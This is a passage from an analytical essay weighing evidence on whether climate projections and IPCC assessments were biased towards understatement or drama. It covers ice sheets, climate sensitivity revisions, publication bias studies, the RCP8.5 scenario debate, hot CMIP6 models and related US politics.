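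Over longer periods, most of the uncertainty about sea level rise comes from the ice sheets. *Sea Level Emulator Intercomparison Project (SLEIP) Phase 1* (Nauels, Möller and colleagues, 2026) compared simplified sea level models for an emissions scenario that roughly represents current policies. The projected rise by 2300 ranged from about 1 to 11 metres, and Antarctica was the largest source of uncertainty. Projections for seawater expansion and glaciers were closer together, but largely because the models shared methods and data, so this agreement is weak evidence that the projections are right.

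### Arctic sea ice

Summer sea ice in the Arctic shrank faster than early models projected, and in September 2012 it fell to a record low of about 3.4 million square kilometres. The decline then slowed, and the 2012 record still stood after the summer of 2025. A comparison of projected and observed ice loss made in autumn 2012 would therefore have suggested that scientists had underestimated the loss by more than a later comparison would.

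Winds and ocean currents can speed up or slow down the loss of ice for a decade or more, so some of the rapid loss before 2012 and some of the slowdown since then may have been natural. The early projections still look too low, but by less than they did in 2012. The ice cover remains much smaller than it was in the 1980s, so the slowdown is not evidence of recovery.

### Heat, rain and thawing soil

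It is much harder to say whether projections of extreme weather were too low. A scientist who predicted only "more heatwaves" in 1990 was right, but gave no number to compare with what happened. Forster and colleagues report that the hottest day of the year, averaged over land outside Antarctica, was 0.49°C hotter in 2016–2025 than in the previous decade. The number of marine heatwave days more than tripled between 1991 and 2025. These figures measure the change in extremes but don't compare it with what scientists expected.

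Since the late 19th century, land has warmed about 1.75 times as much as the ocean, slightly above the ratio of 1.4 to 1.7 that models project by the end of this century. A high ratio is bad for people because they live on land. But the ratio for the extra warming since 2020 falls within the projected range.

Scientists expect heavier downpours because air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. Rainfall records are too patchy to test this well everywhere. Forster and colleagues found little agreement among datasets even for total rainfall on land, and cite an estimate that only 13.4% of the world's land has adequate monitoring of annual rainfall. Downpours are even harder to measure because a storm can pass between two gauges.

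The early IPCC projections left out carbon from thawing permafrost, so they gave no figure for it to compare with events, but the omission must push projections of warming down. The Federation of American Scientists, an American policy group, puts the missing warming from permafrost, wetlands and similar sources at roughly 0.2–0.4°C in *What Our Climate Projections Miss (Some Assembly Required)* (2026). It took this figure from another organisation.

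Some newer calculations do account for thawing permafrost. When Forster and colleagues estimate how much carbon dioxide people can still emit before the world warms by 1.5°C, they subtract 7 billion tonnes for permafrost and similar feedbacks, or about two months of current emissions. Such a small figure is plausible for a limit that the world will reach in a few years, but it would be too low for the centuries over which permafrost can thaw.

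### Did scientists get climate change "so wrong"?

In a 2019 *New York Times* article, "How Scientists Got Climate Change So Wrong", Eugene Linden argued that scientists had underestimated the speed of climate change for decades. He cited a recent *Scientific American* essay in which Oreskes, Oppenheimer and others partly blamed the perceived need for consensus.

Climate researchers reviewed Linden's article for Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*. They objected most strongly to his claim that the IPCC's 1990 report predicted climate change would arrive "at a stately pace". Alexis Berg, a climate scientist at Harvard, quoted the report's forecast of 0.3°C of warming per decade, which the report described as faster than any warming in 10,000 years. Amber Kerr, a researcher at the University of California, Davis,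 accused Linden of selecting underestimates. She cited as a counterexample a 1979 guess by Hansen and others of 3°C of warming by 2035, which now looks far too high.

Linden also wrote, inaccurately, that the IPCC had considered Antarctica's ice stable in its 1990 report. In that report, the IPCC described West Antarctica as a "special concern" but thought a major outflow of ice within a century unlikely. It did become more reassuring about Antarctica in 2001, shortly before the evidence became more worrying.

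The reviewers were defending their own profession, but readers can check the quotations from 1990. The reviewers also conceded part of Linden's case. Berg agreed that polar ice was melting faster than first predicted, and explained that the early predictions were "very cautious" because scientists had known so little about it. Peter Neff, who studies glaciers, wrote that the IPCC had struggled to represent the possibility of a faster collapse in Antarctica. Linden was right about ice but mistakenly treated it as typical of the whole field.

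| Result | Quantity | Projected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | Sea level rise, 1993–2006 (2001 report) | Under 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year |
| Too low | Ice sheets' share of sea level rise over 30 years (1996 report) | Over 2 cm less than observed | Greenland and Antarctica both lost ice faster |
| Too low | Growth of the Earth's energy imbalance | Slower growth | Up about 40% since the Sixth Assessment |
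| Too low, by less since 2012 | Loss of Arctic summer sea ice | Slower loss | Fast loss until 2012, then slower |
| On target or moderately low | Total sea level rise over 30 years (1996 report) | Almost 8 cm | 9–11 cm |
| On target | Warming for a given forcing | 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 | 14 matched, 2 were too high and 1 too low |
| On target, in the upper part of the range | Warming in the latest decade (2021 report) | 0.16–0.36°C | 0.32°C |
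| Too high | Warming, 1988–2017 (Hansen's middle scenario) | 54% more than observed | Slower warming, partly because forcing grew more slowly |
| Too high | Growth of forcing, 1990–2017 (1990 report) | 55% faster than observed | Slower growth |

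## Is there evidence of bias rather than ordinary error?

Sea level rise and the loss of polar ice outpaced many projections, but even a long list of underestimates can't show that scientists tend to underestimate. The examples on such a list depend on who compiled it and when. Brysse and colleagues took many of theirs from the *Copenhagen Diagnosis*, a 2009 review of what climate scientists had learned since the IPCC's 2007 report. Arctic sea ice had shrunk to a record low in 2007, so the review covered it. Projections that had proved roughly right were less likely to stand out.

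Some items on the list also share a cause. The review found that the surface ocean had absorbed 50% more heat between 1963 and 2003 than previously calculated, and that the sea was rising about 80% faster than the IPCC had projected. Water expands as it warms, so the extra heat partly explains the extra rise, as Brysse and colleagues acknowledge. The list also includes carbon dioxide emissions because they were close to the IPCC's highest scenarios, but that was a surprise about economies rather than the climate.

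Ignorance can also produce underestimates, as it did for the ozone hole, when scientists did not yet know some of the chemistry involved. Brysse and colleagues concede that the pattern could have several explanations, including that the climate responds nonlinearly and forecasts keep lagging behind it. They also found a case that leans slightly the other way, in which the IPCC's claims about hurricanes were somewhat more forceful than those in a 2010 review by ten experts with a wide range of opinions.

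### The revision test

A better test is to look at how estimates change from one report to the next. Suppose a panel's best estimate of sea level rise is 50 centimetres, but its members expect the next report to put it at 60. They already have a reason to raise the estimate. If an estimate is an unbiased average of the possible values, nobody should be able to predict the direction of its next revision from what the panel already knows. Over many quantities and many reports, the average revision should be close to zero.

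Five upward revisions out of five would be reasonable grounds for suspicion if upward and downward revisions were equally likely, because the chance of all five going up would be (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. But an unbiased estimate can be more likely to move in one direction than the other. It might have an 80% chance of falling by 1 and a 20% chance of rising by 4, for an average change of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0. Such an estimate will fall five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and someone who only counted directions would wrongly conclude that the panel habitually exaggerates. Estimates of a danger with a long tail can behave like this, usually falling a little and occasionally rising a lot.

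The kind of estimate the panel publishes also matters. If a quantity is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 7, the median is 3 and the average is 4. If the panel publishes the median, its estimate will be too low by 1 on average, although it is as likely to be too high as too low.

Even a steady upward drift across assessments could have causes other than least-drama bias. Later panels may have become too alarmist, which the test can't rule out because it compares one judgement with another, not with the truth. Or panels may update too slowly in both directions. Evidence of least-drama bias in particular would be alarming findings taking longer to enter assessments than equally strong reassuring ones.

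### The reasons for concern

In 2001 the IPCC sorted the dangers of climate change into five "reasons for concern": threats to unique systems such as coral reefs, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total global damage, and large single events such as the collapse of an ice sheet. A diagram showed each as a bar that turned from white through yellow to red as the temperature rose, so people called the bars "burning embers". Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, in *Burning Embers*, report that with each assessment the IPCC has generally assigned a higher risk to the same temperature.

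Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025) report in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)* that several of the thresholds moved by roughly 1°C between the Fifth and Sixth Assessments. Greenpeace adds in *After purple, will we be heading towards black?* that high and very high risks now begin at lower temperatures for all five reasons for concern. Scientists also revised their estimate of how much the world had already warmed, but Marbaix and colleagues calculate that this would move the thresholds by only 0.08°C.

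One team of authors judged all five risks, using much of the same research, so the five upward shifts are closer to a single revision than to five independent ones. The 1 in 32 chance of five independent shifts all going up therefore doesn't apply. The IPCC has updated the framework in three full assessments since 2001. If each counts as one revision, the chance that all three would raise the risks is 1 in 8, which is weak evidence of bias.

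The colours have also changed meaning. In 2001 yellow stood for harm to some systems, or for low risks. Since the Fifth Assessment it has meant that scientists can detect impacts and attribute them to climate change with at least medium confidence. Detection improves as records get longer, so yellow can begin at a lower temperature even if the earlier authors judged the danger correctly. Also, only two of the 19 people who wrote the relevant chapter in 2007 had worked on the 2001 version. The 2001 team had not systematically documented how it reached its judgements, so nobody can now check whether the two teams would have drawn the same diagram from the same evidence.

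Still, changes in definition are unlikely to explain a shift of 1°C in the thresholds for high risk. The IPCC attributes the shift to new evidence, which may be right. But if a panel raises its estimate of a risk only after people have seen the damage, its revisions will tend to be in the same direction, and the panel could anticipate that. Recent teams have recorded individual judgements over several rounds before agreeing on a diagram, which should make future changes in the thresholds easier to explain.

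### The range for climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is a cleaner case, because its definition has hardly changed and the IPCC has given a range for it in every assessment.

| Year of report | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1990, 1995 and 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C | 3.0°C |
| 2007 | 2.0–4.5°C | 3.25°C |
| 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | 3.0°C |
| 2021 | 2.5–4.0°C | 3.25°C |

The midpoint did not move in 1995 or 2001, then rose, fell and rose again, by 0.25°C each time. The five revisions average 0.05°C, which shows no sign of a steady drift. The 2013 report lowered the bottom of the range, citing a longer temperature record among other reasons. The next report reversed that change, so the 2013 authors may have accepted reassuring evidence too readily, but ordinary error could also produce a single reversal.

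Very high climate sensitivity now looks less likely than it did in 2013. The 2013 report put the chance of a sensitivity above 6°C at up to 10%. *Climate Change 2021* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021) gave at least a 90% chance that sensitivity was between 2°C and 5°C. An unbiased estimate of a danger with a long tail would usually change in this way, so the decline doesn't show that the earlier estimate was exaggerated.

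The long tail comes from feedbacks, such as the loss of reflective ice, which amplify warming. Without them, a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the world by about 1.2°C. If feedbacks return a fraction *f* of any warming as further warming, the total warming, or sensitivity, is 1.2 ÷ (1 − *f*). An estimate of 0.6 for *f* gives a sensitivity of 3°C. The sensitivity is about 2.2°C if the true value of *f* is 0.15 lower, and 4.8°C if it is 0.15 higher. Underestimating *f* therefore produces a larger error in the sensitivity than overestimating it by the same amount.

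Reckova and Irsova combined published estimates of climate sensitivity and concluded that researchers prefer to report large ones. After correcting for this, they put the sensitivity between 1.4°C and 2.3°C, entirely below the IPCC's 2021 range. Others have criticised their sample of 16 studies as too small. Corrections of this kind also tend to treat it as a sign of bias when imprecise studies report higher values than precise ones. But overestimating how strongly feedbacks amplify warming raises the sensitivity by more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it, so the same pattern could arise even if researchers published everything.

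### What newspapers and journals select

Freudenburg and Muselli applied something like the revision test to individual findings. Of the 137 newspaper articles they counted, 117 contained worse news than the consensus of the time and 5 contained better news. The share of "worse" articles was similar in both periods, at 84% in 1998–2002 and 90% in 2008.

Only 40 of these articles dealt with observed climate change, and 31 of those reported that it was worse than expected. The other 97 dealt with its implications, such as the risk to a particular species. If nobody had studied that species before, a new threat to it is bad news but does not show that an earlier estimate was too low. One person classified the articles and the senior researcher spot-checked them, but no outsider unaware of the hypothesis classified them independently.

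The larger problem is that bad news may be more likely to reach a newspaper. There were about 23 "worse" articles for every "better" one. If new findings had split evenly, newspapers would have had to be 23 times as likely to cover the bad ones. That seems too strong a preference for editors alone, but journals and universities have already chosen which findings to publish and publicise before editors see them. If journals, universities and editors each favoured bad news by three to one, their combined preference would be 27 to one, more than enough to produce the count from evenly divided findings. If their combined preference were only five to one, the underlying findings would still lean towards "worse" by nearly five to one. We can't tell from the count alone how strong the preference was.

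Patrick Michaels, a climatologist who often argued that others exaggerated global warming, found a similar imbalance in *Nature* and *Science* in 2008. He concluded that the journals had a publication bias, whereas Freudenburg and Muselli concluded that the consensus was too mild. Deciding between these explanations would require a sample of studies chosen before anyone knew their results.

Harlos, Edgell and Hollander (2016), in *No evidence of publication bias in climate change science*, tested a broader set of journals. They gathered 1,154 experimental results from 120 articles in 31 journals and plotted each effect's size against its sample size. The plot had no gap where small studies with weak effects belonged, as it would have if researchers or editors had been discarding weak results.

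The study has limited bearing on least-drama bias, however. It covered only experiments on how climate change affects marine life. To keep positive and negative effects from cancelling out, the researchers also gave every effect a positive sign, which removed any record of whether a result was good or bad news. Harlos and Edgell, with Hollander, nevertheless wrote in *The Conversation* that there was no publication bias in climate change research, a broader claim than the study supports.

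They did find a bias in emphasis. In the most cited journals, the average effect was 2.65 standard deviations in the main text but 5.27 in the abstracts, the short summaries that many people read instead of the paper. In the other journals, the figures were 1.60 and 2.04. Individual scientists are evidently willing to put their most striking results first. This counts against the idea that restraint governs everything they write, but it doesn't show whether they become more cautious when writing assessments.

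### How the reports are worded

In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (2019), Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues looked for caution in the IPCC's language by counting its standard terms for uncertainty. They found 3,191 in the physical science volume of the Fifth Assessment. In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were "medium" or lower, and 58% of the probability terms were "likely" or "unlikely", the weaker end of the scale. The strongest terms, such as "virtually certain", made up at most 8% in any part of the volume. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues called this tone "remarkably conservative" and contrasted it with the overwhelming agreement that humans are changing the climate.

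But scientists can agree that humans cause warming and still be unsure what it will do to rainfall in a particular region. The IPCC's guidance also allows authors to state findings with overwhelming evidence as facts, without any term for uncertainty, so the count omits some of the surest statements. And a hedge can weaken a reassuring sentence as easily as an alarming one. To show that the wording is too cautious, researchers would have to check how often the statements prove correct. If 95% of the outcomes that the IPCC called "likely" came true, authors could have used a stronger word for many of them.

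Flinders University's press release, *IPCC undersells climate ’emergency’* (2019), went further than the study, stating that the threats are "much greater" than the reports suggest because the language is so conservative. A count of words can't establish how large a threat is. The study did find that average confidence was about the same in the summaries as in the chapters, so the summaries were not noticeably more hedged than the science behind them.

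A much larger study found that the summaries lean towards alarm. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims. Some pairs came from the Technical Summary and the Summary for Policymakers of the same IPCC assessment, and others from the Summary for Policymakers and newspaper articles about it. At both stages, the writers shifted towards the more severe end of the scientific range, mainly by emphasising its higher numbers. They rarely went outside the range or singled out the worst emissions scenario.

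The shift was small. According to Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, the models scored each pair from −2 to +2, and the average shift in the IPCC's summaries was 0.08 to 0.26 points, or 4% to 13% of the maximum. All three models' scores shifted in the same direction, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Emphasising the upper end may also be appropriate, since it is more useful than the lower end to people who build sea walls.

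Pielke thinks the study by Galiani and colleagues "comprehensively refutes" the claim that climate scientists deliberately underplay their findings. But Brysse and colleagues did not say it was deliberate, and their main evidence was a comparison of projections with later measurements, which Galiani and colleagues did not attempt. The largest shift between the technical text and the summary was in the 2007 assessment, which left faster ice flow out of its sea level range. So a summary can be more dramatic than the technical text and still be too mild, if the technical text omits something important. The study does count against the idea that the IPCC tones down its findings when it writes the summary.

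### Which temperatures the IPCC discusses

Scientists can also play down a danger by writing little about it. For *Betting on the best case* (2021), Jehn, Schneider and colleagues searched the Fifth Assessment and later special reports for every mention of a temperature. They compared how often each amount of warming was mentioned with its probability if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million, a level that many scenarios without strong climate policies exceed by 2100. Warming of 3°C or more had about a two-thirds probability but accounted for just over 10% of the mentions, and warming of 6°C or more had a 10% probability but accounted for less than 1%.

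The search was crude. One of the three mentions of 8°C in the volume on impacts referred to the temperature that suits salmon. Errors like this make high warming seem better covered than it is, but the search can also miss relevant papers, because a paper about the effects of a high emissions scenario may never state the temperature. The result also depends on the choice of 700 parts per million. Jehn and colleagues expected about 550 if governments carried out their stated policies. They report that at that level the mentions and the probabilities roughly overlap once the 2018 special report on 1.5°C, which governments had requested, is excluded.

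The timing of the IPCC's shift toward lower temperatures also points to the influence of governments. According to *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (2022), the first four assessments paid roughly equal attention to warming above and below 2°C. The focus moved to lower temperatures in the Fifth, and only 14% of the temperatures mentioned in the Sixth were above 2°C. If scientists' restraint were the main cause, it should have affected the earlier reports too. Governments adopted the 2°C target in 2010 and added the 1.5°C goal in 2015, which fits the change better. Jehn and colleagues consider demand from policymakers the most obvious explanation, though they think least-drama bias may have contributed. Whatever the cause, policymakers learn less about warming of 3°C or 4°C than its probability justifies.

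### What experts say when asked individually

The ozone chemist Neil Harris told Brysse and colleagues that every report had "underemphasized" the more extreme possibilities. Surveys can show whether other experts agree. For *Estimating global mean sea-level rise and its uncertainties by 2100 and 2300 from an expert survey* (2020), Benjamin Horton and colleagues asked 106 experts for their own projections. Under very high emissions, the top of the "likely" range for sea-level rise by 2100 in the IPCC's Fifth Assessment was 0.98 metres. Horton's group took this to mean that the IPCC saw a 17% chance of a larger rise, whereas the surveyed experts put the chance at 45%.

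The IPCC's wording is looser than that, because up to a third of the probability could lie above a "likely" range, but 45% is well over a third. Some of the experts' concern came from new research on collapsing ice cliffs, which remains disputed, but a similar survey five years earlier had already produced 42%. People who are more worried may also be more willing to answer a survey, and most of the respondents had not written the IPCC's chapter. So the gap may be between two groups of experts rather than between what the same people think and what they publish.

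For low emissions, the experts' likely range was 0.30 to 0.65 metres, close to the Fifth Assessment's 0.28 to 0.61. They differed from the IPCC mainly about a much hotter world, where the response of the ice sheets matters most. That suggests a specific disagreement about ice, rather than a habit at the IPCC of lowering every estimate.

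## Did the highest emissions scenario and the hottest models exaggerate the danger?

The best evidence that climate research has leaned towards drama concerns RCP8.5, the scenario behind many of the most frightening projections for 2100. In this scenario, the world roughly triples its carbon dioxide emissions by then and burns about five times as much coal. When oil runs out, people turn coal into fuel for their vehicles. The population grows to about 12 billion, whereas the UN now expects about 10 billion. Incomes and energy efficiency improve slowly.

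### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Energy researchers designed RCP8.5 as one of four standard scenarios for climate modellers to share. Kopp (2026), in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, explains that its forcing was at the 90th percentile of the reference scenarios in the literature in September 2007. This did not mean that the world had a 10% chance of reaching that level. As *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* points out, nobody had designed those scenarios to be equally likely. Three of ten published scenarios might include a coal boom, for example, even if the real probability of one is not 30%.

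The scenario seemed less far-fetched in 2011, when its designers published it. Global emissions had grown by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%, and clean energy was still expensive. Brysse and colleagues' decision to list high emissions among the underestimates looks weaker now. According to McSweeney and colleagues, emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, but growth then slowed, and over the past decade emissions have been closer to RCP4.5, a medium scenario.

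RCP8.5 was the only one of the four scenarios without climate policy, which probably contributed to its label, "business as usual". A biologist who wanted to show what would happen if governments did nothing had one standard choice, and could easily mistake one possible future without climate policy for the most likely one. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who made the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The label also spread to distant fields, appearing in *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a paper on coral reefs, and in *How will air quality effects on human health, crops and ecosystems change*.

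Tens of thousands of peer-reviewed studies relied on RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *RCP8.5*. The institute is a think tank that opposes climate regulation, and its figure does not separate studies that treated the scenario as a forecast from those that used it as a stress test. Many researchers also had a technical reason to choose it, because a strong forcing makes the climate's response stand out from natural variability and computing time is scarce. For the Fifth Assessment, only 12 models simulated how the carbon cycle would respond to future emissions, and Carbon Brief's *How carbon cycle feedbacks could make global warming worse* reports that they did so only for RCP8.5.

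### The critics and a defence

In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal to follow RCP8.5. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, because cheaper clean energy and a plateau in coal use were making it less plausible every year. Scientific American reported that they also worried such scenarios could make the Paris Agreement's goals look less achievable than they were.

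Roger Pielke Jr. and Ritchie argued more broadly in *Distorting the view of our climate future* (2021) that climate researchers and the IPCC had misused scenarios for more than a decade. They said researchers had treated an extreme scenario as the likely future without climate policy and had compared it with lower-emissions scenarios that assumed different populations and economies. Crediting climate policy with the whole difference between two such scenarios exaggerates what the policy achieves.

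Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the scenario in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They calculated that total emissions to date were within 1% of the scenario's, and argued that it was still the best match up to mid-century under governments' stated policies. Comparing totals makes sense because warming depends mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide people have emitted. But a total responds slowly when the trend changes. Suppose the world has emitted 2,000 billion tonnes and now emits 40 billion a year. If a scenario has annual emissions rising by 1 billion tonnes every year while real emissions stay flat, after ten years its annual emissions are 25% too high, but its total is only about 2% too high. So RCP8.5 could be adequate for studying the 2030s and still be a bad guide to 2100, when its assumptions about coal matter most.

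The slow correction fits poorly with the theory of least-drama bias, which predicts that scientists would have examined the coal assumptions closely before treating the results as a forecast. The scenario remained standard for about 15 years, partly because of inertia. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, write that the previous set of scenarios took from 2015 to 2020 to pass from energy modellers through the final climate simulations, and that research on impacts could start only after that. An impact researcher may therefore be working with ideas about energy that are ten years old. Such delays can preserve an estimate that is too high as easily as one that is too low.

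### Progress or exaggeration?

In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues published seven new scenarios for the next generation of climate models, none of them equivalent to SSP5-8.5. They called its emissions "implausible", citing the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. Under the new "High" scenario, the world warms by about 3.3°C by 2100, with a range of 2.5°C to 4.4°C.

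Scientists and critics disagree about what this change means. RCP8.5 was a reasonable warning if it was plausible in 2011 and governments and engineers then steered the world away from it, but an exaggerated one if it was never plausible. Chris Smith, who co-authored the new set, told Carbon Brief that the scenario had not been implausible in 2010 and that people had since made it implausible.

Hausfather and his co-authors put expected warming by 2100 at about 2.8°C in the new medium scenario, which approximates current policies, and about 1.7°C higher in RCP8.5. But scenarios without climate policy in the IPCC's database averaged about 3.5°C, so they attribute only about 0.7°C of the difference to progress. The remaining 1.0°C is the gap between an average future without climate policy and an extreme one. On these figures, someone who called RCP8.5 "business as usual" overstated the warming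 expected without climate policy by about 1°C. The calculation is approximate, because nobody knows what the world would have done without climate policy, and the database includes scenarios from after 2011 that already reflect some cheaper clean energy.

The old scenarios were also too optimistic at the low end. Van Vuuren and colleagues found many of the lowest emission paths inconsistent with what has happened since 2020, and in the lowest new scenario warming peaks at about 1.7°C. Kopp considers the lowest path in the previous set, SSP1-1.9, even less likely than the highest. Researchers thus used both an implausibly dangerous scenario and an implausibly safe one, though only the dangerous one became known as business as usual.

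### The models that ran too hot

Some climate models may also have exaggerated the warming. In *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models* (2020), Mark Zelinka and colleagues examined 27 models from the generation used in the Sixth Assessment. The models' climate sensitivity ranged from 1.8°C to 5.6°C, and ten were above 4.5°C, the top of the IPCC's long-standing range. The high values arose mainly because low clouds outside the tropics became thinner or less extensive as the simulated world warmed, and so reflected less sunlight.

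Most of these models were not obviously worse than their predecessors, and some simulated today's clouds better. But several of the hottest produced more warming in recent decades than thermometers had recorded, and one American model, CESM2, simulated an ice age far too cold to fit the geological evidence. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined the historical record, ancient climates and the physics of feedbacks, and estimated a lower sensitivity than the hottest models had, with a likely range of 2.6–3.9°C. HeraldNet's *Comment* ran this result under a headline that described carbon's effect on temperature as "worse than we thought". The bottom of the range had risen by about a degree, but the top had fallen from 4.5°C.

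The IPCC gave the hot models less weight in its 2021 assessment. Earlier assessments had based their temperature projections largely on the spread of the models, but this one also used observed warming and a separate assessment of climate sensitivity. The method shows little sign of a least-drama bias, because the IPCC's 90% range for sensitivity began at 2°C and so excluded the coolest models as well as the hottest. The faster warming since 2023 has revived the argument for a high sensitivity, but the IPCC had good reasons for its choice in 2021.

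Researchers who study impacts did not always follow the IPCC. Hausfather and four colleagues warned in *Nature* in 2022 about a "hot model" problem, in which people were still averaging all the models equally. If four models have a sensitivity of 3°C and one has a sensitivity of 5.5°C, the average is 3.5°C, higher than four of the five. Hausfather and his colleagues recommended leaving out models that warm implausibly fast, or studying the effects of a given amount of warming, such as 2°C, regardless of when it occurs.

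When researchers run a hot model with an extreme scenario, the two errors multiply. If the most likely forcing in 2100 is 5.1 watts per square metre and each watt causes 0.5°C of warming, the total is about 2.6°C. A researcher who combines a forcing of 8.5 watts with a model that warms by 0.7°C per watt gets almost 6°C. The forcing is 67% too high and the response 40% too high, but the warming is 133% too high.

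### The scenario in American politics

Politicians had criticized RCP8.5 well before the new set appeared. In 2018 the White House dismissed a federal climate report partly because of it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Scientists now say this worst-case climate scenario is ‘implausible’* (2026). An executive order of May 2025 listed the scenario among examples of misleading science. It repeated two points from the scientific debate, that the scenario assumed more coal than people could recover and that scientists had warned against presenting it as likely.

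President Trump went much further in May 2026 with his claim about an admission by the UN's climate committee. McSweeney and colleagues pointed out that a scenario cannot fail as a forecast because it is not one. The group that designed the new set of scenarios works under the World Climate Research Programme, not the IPCC. Detlef van Vuuren, its lead author, said the IPCC's input had counted the same as any other reviewer's.

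On 25 August the administration proposed amending the Fifth National Climate Assessment, the main federal report on climate change, which the previous administration had published in 2023. Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026) write in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* that the change would add caveats calling the worst-case projections "implausible". Frazin (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* that the administration also used the notice to tell federal agencies not to treat the scenario as expected, likely or "policy-relevant". The public had 15 days to comment.

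Kopp, a sea level researcher at Rutgers University, agreed that RCP8.5 was not a central scenario. He cited projections in which the forcing in 2100 has a median of 5.1 watts per square metre and a 0.5% chance of exceeding 8.5. But he objected to treating an unlikely scenario as irrelevant to policy, since engineers who design flood defences routinely plan for unlikely events. He added that simulations with very high emissions show what a world 4°C warmer would be like, because more of the models reach that temperature before 2100. Researchers can use those results without assuming that emissions will be that high.

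In *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler (2026) counted 113 mentions of RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 in 98 passages of the assessment. Its authors called the scenario "very high" in 84 passages and "high" in six, and did not describe it in the other eight. They never called it business as usual. The administration was therefore proposing to correct a mistake that other researchers had made but the assessment's authors had avoided.

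Dessler also argued that the temperatures remain plausible even if the emissions do not. He ran a simple climate model 841 times for each scenario, varying factors such as climate sensitivity and how fast the ocean absorbs heat, but keeping only combinations consistent with past warming. With intermediate emissions, the warmest 0.5% of runs, only about four, exceeded the median for SSP5-8.5, which was around 4°C. If emissions with a probability of 0.5% are implausible, it is hard to call a temperature with the same probability plausible. Still, 0.5% probably understates the overall chance of 4°C, because Dessler assumed a forcing of about 4.5 watts per square metre and the median in Kopp's projections is higher.

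His argument also works better for some impacts than for others. A heatwave depends on the temperature, whatever combination of emissions and sensitivity produced it. But seawater becomes more acidic by absorbing carbon dioxide, and the air would contain far more of the gas in RCP8.5 than in a world that reached 4°C because the climate was unusually sensitive. A study of coral could therefore use a plausible temperature and still exaggerate the acidity. Dessler acknowledged that researchers could study sensitive models with intermediate emissions directly, but said little such work had been published.

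Kopp's comparison of the extreme scenarios also shows that the criticism was one-sided. The amendment's subtitle refers to "Implausible High-Emission Scenario Dependence", but Kopp considers the assessment's lowest scenario less likely than its highest. An official concerned only with plausibility would have questioned both.

### How a medium scenario could bring 4°C

Hausfather (2026), in *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk*, makes a stronger case for continuing to study 4°C. In the medium scenario, the best estimate of warming by 2100 is about 2.9°C. But the climate may be more sensitive than scientists think, and warming may weaken the ability of forests, soils and oceans to absorb carbon, leaving more of each year's emissions in the air. If both are true, the same emissions could warm the world by 4°C. In their May article, Hausfather, Peters and Forster used a provisional version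 of the scenario and estimated a 90% range for warming by 2100 of 2.1°C to 3.7°C, with about a 2% chance of at least 4°C.

The world keeps warming until emissions reach roughly zero, so the odds of high warming rise if emissions continue into the next century. For 2150, Hausfather gives a 77% chance of more than 3°C of warming, about 30% for more than 4°C and 6% for more than 5°C. In the High scenario, the chance of more than 4°C by then is about 70%.

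Pielke objected in a comment under the article that Hausfather was confusing "model worlds with the real world". The designers of the new scenarios deliberately gave them no probabilities and meant the High scenario as an exploration. Pielke noted that its total emissions by 2150 equal those of RCP8.5 by 2100, and asked, "We doing this again?" He is right that a 30% chance of 4°C by 2150 depends on more than a century of assumed emissions, and readers could easily mistake it for a forecast. His objection applies less to the 2% figure for 2100. That figure also assumes an emissions path, but one close to current policies, and the spread around it comes from uncertainty about the climate's response.

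Earlier projections probably missed some of this response. Modellers left out thawing permafrost, and they usually set the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air in advance instead of calculating it from emissions, so any extra carbon that warming released from soils or forests could not raise the concentration. Van Vuuren and colleagues want most of the new simulations to start from emissions, so that each model calculates how much carbon dioxide remains in the air. They expect this to produce a wider range of concentrations.

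Climate research could therefore overstate emissions while assessments understated the physical response. Energy modellers and impact researchers kept using a future with too much coal, while assessment writers left out feedbacks and ice flow that they could not yet calculate. These errors can partly offset each other. If a projection assumes 40% too much forcing but 20% too little warming per watt, its projected warming will be only 12% too high (1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12). Correcting only the scenario would make the projection 20% too low.

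## How much evidence should an alarming claim need?

Comparing old projections with measurements can show that scientists underestimated a danger, but not how sure they should have been before raising the alarm. Philosophers have debated that question since the mid-20th century, mostly using examples from medicine and industry.

The best-known argument comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough. Rudner thought this depended on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. How serious a mistake would be is a moral question, so Rudner concluded that scientists make moral judgements while doing science, not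 only when they choose what to study.

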